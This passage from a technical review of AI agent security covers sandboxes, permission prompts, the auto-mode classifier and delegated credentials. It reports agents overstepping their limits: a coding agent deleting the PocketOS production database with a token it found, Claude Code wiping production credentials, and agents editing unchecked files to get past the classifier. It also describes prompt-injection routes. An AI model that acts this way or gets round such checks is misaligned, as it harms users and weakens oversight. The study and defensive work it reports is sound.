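The attack also differed from the Tymshare case, where the compiler misused its own licence. Claude used the user's access to read her files, but uploaded them with the attacker's key. A check for misuse of the user's credentials would have missed the upload, which used none of them.

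Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it refuses uploads under any other key. It has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers. The fix therefore works only as long as the agent doesn't take control of the guest system.

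The repair works because Anthropic knows which token every legitimate request to its API should carry. A similar rule would be harder to write for GitHub, where uploading is ordinary work and one developer may use several accounts. Shortening the list of allowed destinations helps, but Anthropic says any setup that allows outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read.

Anthropic reports that the widely used components (the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's own filters) held in every deployment, and that the flaws were in the code it had built around them. These incidents were disclosed by a single company and can't establish how often each kind of component fails, but they suggest that custom code is the first place to look for flaws.

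### Separate rights for each stage

Keeping private data and network access apart can limit a leak. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) starts from what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Many legitimate jobs need all three, so a single sandbox around the whole job has to allow them all.

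Sandlock is a process sandbox for Linux that can divide a job into stages with different rights. For example, if the assistant has to read a folder of medical bills and then look up a clinic's opening hours, the first stage could read the folder but have no network access. The second could use the network but not open the folder, and would receive only what the first stage sent through a pipe, which carries one program's output to the next. If a web page hijacked the second stage, it still couldn't open the bills.

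Before a program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules to enforce, such as which folders a stage may read. When a decision depends on what the program does while running, such as which address it tries to reach, the kernel passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the action. Sandlock does all this without administrator rights.

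The supervisor can also apply rules to individual web requests, distinguishing a download from an upload or one part of a site from another. A rule like that could have separated the two functions of Anthropic's API, if Cowork never needed to upload files itself. Sandlock can read encrypted requests only if the program inside the sandbox accepts the sandbox's certificate. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only where the connection goes.

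Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including attempts to read outside the permitted folders, connect to a forbidden host and read one stage's private data from another. All ten turned out as the rules required. These were simple tests of whether the rules worked, and no attacker tried to get around them.

Sandlock's overhead was small, adding about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. The typical round trip for messages that the supervisor had to inspect rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still far less than a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

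Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what a stage can reach but not what it writes into the pipe, so a bill with hidden instructions could still get the first stage to pass on private details. They also say the developer has to divide the job sensibly, because Sandlock enforces whatever division she specifies. For computers shared by mutually hostile users, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

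A third limit, which matters more for self-modifying agents, is that Sandlock trusts the harness that sets the rules for each stage. An agent that can rewrite its harness could give the next stage broader rights, and Sandlock would allow them.

### Permission for the file, not its name

Sandboxes and permission rules usually identify a file by its path, but the file at that path may be a link to another file. A check can therefore approve one file while the program acts on a different one. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to this mismatch. In one group of attacks, six assistants asked the user to approve a change to a file with a harmless name, but the change was made to a different file in the user's home directory.

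Code can also get through a sandbox in a file that runs later. The sandbox lets an agent write the file to its permitted folder and treats it as data, but a code editor outside the sandbox may then run it as a program.

Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts the entire agent in a sandbox that cannot read the project, start other programs or open a network connection. The agent must send every request to a broker outside the sandbox. The broker works out which actual file, program or address the request would affect, then applies the rules to that object. When it uses the object, it checks again that it has reached the same one. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox with rules generated from the same policy.

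Some requests need a person's approval, including writes to the folders that hold an agent's own settings and hooks. The broker shows the reviewer the actual file that the agent's chosen name points to. An approval covers one request on that file, works once and expires after ten minutes. If the agent points the name somewhere else in the meantime, the approval no longer applies.

Commey tested the design against 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents.

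| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools, paths and hosts | 66 | 0 |
| The same list and a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 |
| Broker, but no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 |
| Full design | 2 | 14 |

The sandbox around commands stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another tool to run, because the harm happened later and outside the sandbox. With the broker alone, ten attacks succeeded because the agent bypassed it. Sandboxing the agent blocked that route. Two attacks succeeded against the full design, both by disguising a secret and sending it to an allowed address. Tying permission to the right file can't prevent this if the agent is allowed both to read the secret and to use the address.

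The 14 held attacks are contained only if the reviewer refuses them. The figure of 56 is not a failure rate for any commercial agent, because Commey's command sandbox is an approximation and doesn't protect sensitive files within the project. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, now blocks writes to several of the locations these attacks used.

The full design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. The failures involved building software with a helper program, setting up a separate Python environment and using a shortcut that saves all changes at once. A request that did no work took 4.0 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the design. Users would probably notice the failed workflows much more than the delay.

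The trusted code is 3,164 lines long, excluding outside libraries, which is short enough for an engineer to read. But Commey found eight flaws in it while building the tests. Seven involved the confusion between names and objects that the design was meant to prevent. The prototype runs only on macOS, and the tests used one small project and no off-the-shelf agent.

### The price of containing the environment first

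Anthropic recommends building the boundary first and only then training or instructing the model to behave well, mainly because a boundary works regardless of why the agent tried to cross it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that has found an unwelcome shortcut or an attacker's hidden text. Defences in the model only make failure less likely. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

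The cases of the phished employee and the approved domain support this recommendation, since the model had no clear sign of trouble in either. They also show that a boundary helps only if its rules cover the route the data takes. The files left Cowork even though it already had a virtual machine and an egress proxy.

Isolation also hides the agent from other defences. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on staff computers for signs of attack. That software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Commey's broker avoids part of the problem by signing a record of every request, though a company's existing security software would still have to use those records.

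Strict boundaries also break ordinary work, so users make exceptions. Claude Code lets them list commands that don't work in the sandbox, and those commands then run with the user's full access. If such a command uses a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation therefore advises keeping each exception narrow.

For a personal assistant, the most serious limitation of a sandbox is that it does not check how the agent uses the authority available to it. When a malicious email gets the assistant to forward the mailbox, the request goes to an allowed domain with the right token, so a check like the one that repaired Cowork would let it through. Such a check would also let through the bulk refunds that a false memory caused in tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues, because an assistant that issues refunds must be able to reach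 the payment service.

The logs may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic notes that once hidden text has steered an agent into such an action, the logs show only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic checks the results that tools return before the model reads them, which can catch some attacks earlier but adds delay and misses others. A narrower credential would also limit the damage. An assistant whose token can read mail but not send it cannot forward the mailbox by email, even if the sandbox allows traffic to the provider.

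## Do permission prompts and automatic approvals hold?

Permission prompts protect a user only while she reads them, and most people seem to stop reading carefully. An automatic approver doesn't tire, and in its vendor's tests it caught many more of the obviously dangerous commands than people did. It does much worse when the danger depends on how much an ambiguous request authorizes. People and automatic approvers both usually judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do.

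### From proposed action to decision

When the model in Claude Code proposes a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness first checks it against a list of permission rules. As Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Answering Is Administering*, each rule names a tool, sometimes with a pattern, and allows matching calls, denies them or always requires a prompt. A deny rule overrides any allow rule that matches the same call. The harness combines rules from the company's administrator, the user, the project and the current session. A call stops at a prompt if an "ask" rule matches it or no rule allows it.

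In manual mode the user answers the permission prompt, while in auto mode a classifier, which is a second language model, assesses whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which calls the classifier checks. Tools that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations beyond the project.

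The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage re-examines whatever the first one flagged, reasoning step by step. If the second stage also flags the call, the harness blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user.

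The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and hidden text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. One of the default block rules covers changes to the agent's own permission settings. The classifier's refusals are more reliable than a prohibition in the agent's instructions because the harness enforces them, but the trusted core now includes another language model.

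### Once, always, or without asking

Approving a call once covers only that call. Choosing "always allow" saves a rule, and later calls that match the rule run without a prompt. The user may therefore grant a little or a lot, depending on the rule. A rule for one code formatter is narrow, but a rule for every Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can read files, delete them or open a network connection. Turning prompts off lets the agent act without asking.

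Many users give agents broad permissions in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on, because they would let the riskiest commands run without the classifier checking them.

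A project's settings cannot switch on auto mode or the bypass mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This stops a stranger's project, or an agent that edits the project's settings, from turning prompts off. The user's own settings can still select the bypass mode, so those settings need protection from the agent.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and later reported a figure of 97%. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe.

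Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

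The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at her own computer. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product. Even so, the gap is large, and low stakes alone don't easily explain why refusals fell over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the people or their tasks may explain part of this gap.

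One remedy is to ask the user less often. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, so users have fewer decisions to make and can give each one more attention.

### Auto mode's error rates in use

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Anthropic tested the full classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let 17% of them through.

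Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 benign actions and 20 overeager ones, all of which reach the classifier. The expected numbers are:

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 85 | 1.3 |
| Both stages | 4 | 3.4 |

The second stage prevents 81 needless blocks but lets about two more overeager actions through. With both stages, the classifier blocks about 21 actions, 4 of them harmless, so roughly one block in five is a mistake. These mistaken blocks do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The three or four overeager actions that get through run without anyone being asked to approve them. The total harm depends on what those actions do, such as whether one deletes a scratch file or a production database.

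The miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or between two and six of the 20.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as permission without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

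*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege different defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction was in the user's own message. That is often right, but relying on the user's words does not protect someone like the phished employee who pasted an attacker's prompt. Anthropic now lists sending code or secrets to outside parties among the actions the classifier should never approve, even on request. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

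### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The user's general aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake would do. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job" for a given ticket when other people had similar jobs.

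Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each one with a fixed list of authorised targets, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

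At the first of these rates, 16 of the 20 overeager actions in the example would get through. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, many of them presumably blatant, while this test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling a user's job from a colleague's may require looking up its owner, but the classifier doesn't receive the result, which is withheld to protect it from hidden instructions.

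The unchecked file edits account for the rest of the difference. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list directly. Auto mode let these edits run, and all 51 unauthorised ones succeeded. The test probably overstates this problem for most real clusters, where editing a local file would not cancel a job, but the problem matters for any project whose files control live systems. A self-modifying agent's project files may include those that guide its later behaviour.

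In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach with permission checks turned off. They ran four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a messy folder, and Claude Code deleted everything in it, including the only copy of a set of production credentials.

The overreach rate depended heavily on the harness. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overreached in 27.7% of runs, compared with 1.1% for OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks overall in this test. The two products also differ in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the lower rate to asking alone.

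In a smaller set of 76 paired tasks, Claude Code, running unguarded on the model GLM-4.6, also overreached more often when the task didn't explicitly state what the user permitted. Removing that statement raised the share of tasks on which it overreached from 0.0% to 17.1%. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks. Anthropic's 17% is a different measure, the share of overeager actions that a classifier missed.

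*SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of tasks across 10,000 runs. Its method searches for scenarios that bring out such behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often overreach occurs in everyday use. The worked example still lacks the share of individual actions that are overeager, and neither study can provide it.

Newer tests suggest the classifier has improved since April. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it for two weeks, and Anthropic then gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

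Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other content. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation before believing that the problem is solved.

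### What a command does after approval

Suppose an assistant asks to install a package that formats dates, and the prompt shows one line with the package's name. If the user approves, the package manager downloads the package and its dependencies, and may then run their setup scripts with the same access as the installation command. One of those scripts could read a key file or change what runs when the computer starts, and the user would have approved it without seeing its code.

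The classifier has the same difficulty. Anthropic instructs it to judge what a command really does, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier examines the script. But it can't examine code that arrives with a download. By default, auto mode also lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. The first remaining attack Willison thought of was a malicious package.

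Local files can also hide a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files and rebuild the program. In one, the command deletes only the build files. In the other, the project's build instructions make it delete the source code and its history too. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

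The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, executes the command with the network disabled, and records the effects. A language model then receives a short report of those effects, along with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was refused.

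Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a version with a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these. On a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. One of the six was auto mode, but both its agent and its classifier ran on models from other companies, so the comparison doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

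Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It could not send an email, show the result to an approver and then take the email back. A script can also run harmlessly during the trial and cause harm at a later build or startup, so the approver is instructed not to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

### Answering a prompt and editing the rules

A company may let a phone app or a security service answer permission prompts during long sessions. Each answer should allow or deny only one call, within limits the user has set. Editing the rules is a much larger power because it affects every later call, including calls that other people will answer. If the app or service can also edit the rules, the harness may check each call correctly and still permit something the user forbade at the start.

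Fei and colleagues found that several widely used coding agents don't fully separate the power to answer a permission prompt from the power to change the permission rules.

"Always allow" makes it harder to separate answers from rules, because it is an answer that also adds a rule. Refusing all such answers would bring back the prompts that wore users out, so Fei and colleagues instead propose a condition on the whole session. If *M*(*R*) is the set of actions that the rules *R* forbid, and *R*₀ is the user's original rules, then every later set *R* must satisfy *M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀). An answer can stop repeat prompts for a permitted kind of call, but it can never allow an action that the original rules forbid.

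A harness that doesn't record who wrote each rule has to treat every restriction as the user's own. If it keeps that record, it can let each party remove only the restrictions that party added. The condition must also cover the sandbox wherever the sandbox takes its limits from the same rules. As with Hossain and Mahmud's floor, the user must loosen a limit herself, here through a route that the answering party can't use.

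### When a person should decide

People are better reviewers than the figures on routine prompts suggest. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the work in terms of what the user wants, which she knows better than any classifier. When auto mode wrongly allows an action, it has typically misread what she consented to, and she can easily correct that.

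Human approval therefore suits actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to describe, such as a payment, a message to a new recipient or the deletion of shared data. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode ask for confirmation, rather than refuse outright as it does now, when a risky action may well be authorised. In their test, auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-impact settings and 9.2% in low-impact ones.

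Users also have to understand what a permission prompt is asking them to approve, which is why Cowork doesn't rely on its users to judge shell commands. Even developers, who can read these commands, rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works only if users are watching and notice the problem in time.

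A useful prompt would show a command's effects instead of the command itself. Caper's reports list the files changed and what changed in them, any credentials read, and each attempted connection and the program that made it. For one dependency check, the report was 3.4 kilobytes, while the full record of the program's activity was 165 kilobytes. A person would need something even shorter, listing the actual file or account affected, the recipient of any data, and whether the action can be undone. The harness should write this description from what it has observed, because an agent that has followed a malicious email may describe its action misleadingly.

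Before the assistant forwards a mailbox, such a prompt could show the recipient and the number of messages. The user needs no technical knowledge to refuse, but may approve without reading after dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

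## What authority does an agent receive when it acts for a user?

An agent's authority depends on its kind of access and usually exceeds what any one request requires. The agent may use the user's signed-in session, hold a copy of a key, receive a limited token, or use its own identity with a record of who delegated to it. In all four cases, the service receives no record of what the user asked the agent to do.

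### Four kinds of access

When the assistant uses the user's browser session, the mail provider receives each request with her login and can't distinguish it from a request she made herself.

A copied API key works for anyone who holds it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out that a service can't tell the intended agent from a hijacked one that presents the same key (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). People often leave such keys in configuration files and logs, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

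The permissions in an OAuth token are called scopes, and each one allows a broad kind of access, such as reading mail. The provider can refuse a request to send mail if the token has only the reading scope. The provider can usually identify which application made a request, but not whether the request came from a user's click or a model's output.

An agent with its own identity can present a token that names both the agent and the user. The provider can then record which agent acted for which user and apply stricter rules to agents, such as requiring confirmation before a deletion.

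| Kind of access | Who appears to be acting | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed session | The user | Her own rights on the site |
| Copied key | The account that owns the key | The key's permissions, often the whole account |
| Scoped OAuth token | An application the user approved | The scopes she approved |
| Own identity with a delegation record | The agent, on behalf of the user | The token's scopes and any rules the service has for agents |

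### The PocketOS deletion

In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, agree in their published accounts that the agent used a valid key and that nobody had asked for the deletion.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to call the function that deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's API carried out the call just as it would have for a deployment script.

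Other details depend on Crane's account, as reported in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. He said the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which took nine seconds. Crane also wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

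According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane said the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. When critics accused him of giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He also published the agent's written explanation, which attributed the deletion to a guess that only the test environment would be affected. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation after the fact.

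Crane wrote that the agent had also deleted the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did for one made in the dashboard.

Railway also offered narrower tokens, including some that work only in one project or environment. With a token for only the test environment, the agent should not have been able to access production. But these tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe them as limiting which operations it can perform. A production token created for managing domains might therefore still have allowed the deletion. Giving the agent a separate identity wouldn't have prevented the deletion if the agent could still read a file containing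 a working key.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange lets a program trade a token it already has for one made for a particular service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the method and is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Suppose the assistant needs to read the user's mail. It sends two tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token identifies the user, and the actor token identifies the assistant. The assistant also names the mail service and the scope it wants. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which can grant less access than the subject token and may last only a minute. The subject token can also list who may act for the user, so the server can refuse anyone else.

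Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of token the server might issue. An impersonation token identifies only the user, so the mail service can't distinguish the assistant from her. A delegation token identifies both of them, and the assistant keeps its own identity. If the assistant sends only the user's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, because it can't identify the party acting for her.

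The contents of a delegation token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-17" }
}
```

The first two fields name the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The third gives the expiry time, noon UTC on 7 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The `sub` field names the user as the subject, and `act` names the assistant as the actor. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token.

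A delegation token names the assistant, which makes the logs clearer but does not limit what the assistant can do. A hijacked assistant with a delegation token for every mail scope can do as much damage as one with an impersonation token for the same scopes.

The assistant might also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of the job. The authorization server can record this by naming the sub-agent as the current actor and placing the assistant's name inside that entry as an earlier actor. However, under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. The mail service therefore can't refuse the sub-agent's request on the ground that the assistant lacked the right to make it. To keep the sub-agent within the assistant's rights, the authorization server has to narrow the sub-agent's rights when it issues the token, which the standard allows but doesn't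 require.

### What scopes leave out

A scope describes a kind of operation rather than the particular result a user asks for. Surapani and colleagues note that the scope `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the content. Similarly, `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, how often the agent may read them, or that access should end when the task does, so a token may still be valid an hour after the agent finishes.

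Scopes also treat each operation separately. A user may be happy for her assistant to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file to someone, which a token with both scopes permits.

A newer IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can add structured details such as a maximum payment. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent finds one for $847, and the permission for the task sets a limit of $1,500. With structured details, the payment service could check the amount and the merchant. But the user never mentioned $1,500, so someone has to choose that figure or a program has to infer it. The standard provides neither a way to turn the user's request into such limits nor a vocabulary that every payment service would understand.

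### Combining the limits

Surapani and colleagues organise the parties to a request into a "principal hierarchy". A principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity or authority matters to the request. The human user is at the top, followed by the operator (the organisation that sets up the agent), the main agent, its sub-agents, and finally the tools and services that carry out the work.

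No single party's rights are enough to limit an agent's authority. An operator may forbid something that the user could do herself. The operator may also give the agent access to records that this user has no right to see, because the agent serves other people too. And the user and the operator may both permit an operation that has nothing to do with the current task.

The agent's effective authority should therefore be the intersection of all three limits:

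*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the agent may do, and *T* is what the task needs. Each is a set of operations on particular resources, like the privileges in Gallo's definition of a confused deputy. An operation is allowed only if it belongs to all three sets.

For example, suppose an office assistant serves a whole company, and an employee asks it to summarise today's mail about a contract.

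| Operation | User may do it | Agent may do it | Task needs it | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read today's messages in her mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change where her mail is forwarded | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read a colleague's mail about the contract | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If one of today's messages contains hidden instructions to forward the mailbox, an enforcement point that applies this rule blocks the forwarding, even if the model has been completely misled. The instructions could still distort the summary, because writing the summary is part of the task.

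Now suppose that one message has a long attachment and the assistant gives it to a sub-agent to read. The sub-agent's authority should be:

*E*₂ = *E* ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*₂

Here, *A*₂ is what the sub-agent may do in general, perhaps read documents and browse the web. *T*₂ is what the smaller task needs, access to this one attachment. The sub-agent can read the attachment but can't browse the web, because *E* doesn't include web access. It also can't read the other messages, because the smaller task doesn't need them.

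This is attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when one party passes it to another. Because *E*₂ is always a subset of *E*, the rule holds no matter how many sub-agents follow. Some capability tokens, such as macaroons and Biscuit tokens, implement attenuation by letting any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

*T*, the set of permissions the task needs, is the hardest to determine. The user's and the agent's rights are normally recorded in some system, but the task's needs must be inferred from a sentence the user typed. If the model infers them after reading a malicious email, the email may influence the result. Some designs avoid this by fixing the task's permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted.

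At PocketOS, the customer had the right to delete production data, and the token gave the agent the same right, even though its job in the test environment didn't require it. Checking the call against the task would have blocked the deletion, but Railway couldn't do that because the call didn't describe the task.

The intersection rule also doesn't limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted operations. An assistant allowed to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals on its own.

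### What current systems lack

Surapani and colleagues based their conclusions on a literature review. They screened about 180 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and kept 89. Two of the researchers then independently rated ten families of mechanisms, such as OAuth and sandboxing, against seven requirements. They disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings and settled those by discussion.

Only two ratings were "complete". Capability systems were rated complete for ensuring that delegated authority only shrinks, and sandboxes for enforcing limits on the host computer. Both ratings apply only within the mechanism's narrow scope.

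The largest gap was in limiting how an agent combines information over many calls. No mechanism was rated above "partial" for keeping that combined use within the original task. Methods for tracing a request back to a person and for ending access on time work fairly well inside one organisation, but fail when a task crosses into another. The ratings cover published work and don't measure how often real systems fail.

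The review also discusses the agent platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose access controls can limit which kinds of tools an agent may call. However, the agent's credential contains nothing about the user's task, and the service that receives a call can identify the agent but not the limits the user set. With impersonation, by contrast, the service can identify the user but not the agent.

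Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, used a stricter standard. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and asked whether the agent would still be limited to what someone had explicitly delegated to it. They derived eight requirements, including attenuation, short-lived tokens and checks outside the model.

They applied these requirements to three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. By default, none of the three toolkits met any of the eight requirements, so a hijacked agent could call any tool available to it. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system.

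MCP did better because it uses OAuth, with short-lived tokens that work on only one server. But it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi's finer ratings are less reliable, because two of their tables give MCP different ratings for key rotation, revocation and audit.

These results concern default settings and specifications. For evidence from live systems, Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 remote MCP servers. Over 40% of them offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

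Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower token at each step and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform only the actions delegated to it, an average of 1.5. The broker enforced the grants it received, but people who set up real agents would still have to write grants that narrow, and a hijacked agent could still misuse any action within its grant. The tests did not use a language model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product of this kind.

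### A separate principal or an extension of the user?

Security specialists argue that an agent should have its own identity, contrary to much current practice. NIST argues that an agent should have its own credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. When people share their logins with agents, nobody can reliably tell afterwards who did what. This matters especially for payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove that a person authorised a transaction. After the PocketOS deletion, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent is "a new kind of identity" and needs its own account and audit trail, with minimal rights.

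A personal assistant on a laptop usually works as an extension of its user instead. This is convenient because it requires no new accounts and works with services that only allow human users. It also has a security advantage, because an agent that acts only with the user's rights can't do anything she couldn't do herself. An agent with broad rights of its own can become a confused deputy, using those rights to do things for its user that she isn't allowed to do. In the office example, the employee could read her colleague's mail by asking such an assistant for a summary.

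The two sides partly address different questions, because an agent can have its own identity without having its own authority. A delegation token identifies the assistant as the actor, but the assistant's rights still come from the user, and the intersection rule prevents them from exceeding the user's own. For an assistant that serves one person, this combines most of the advantages of both approaches. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a schedule or works for a whole team, because there may be no single user whose rights set the limit.

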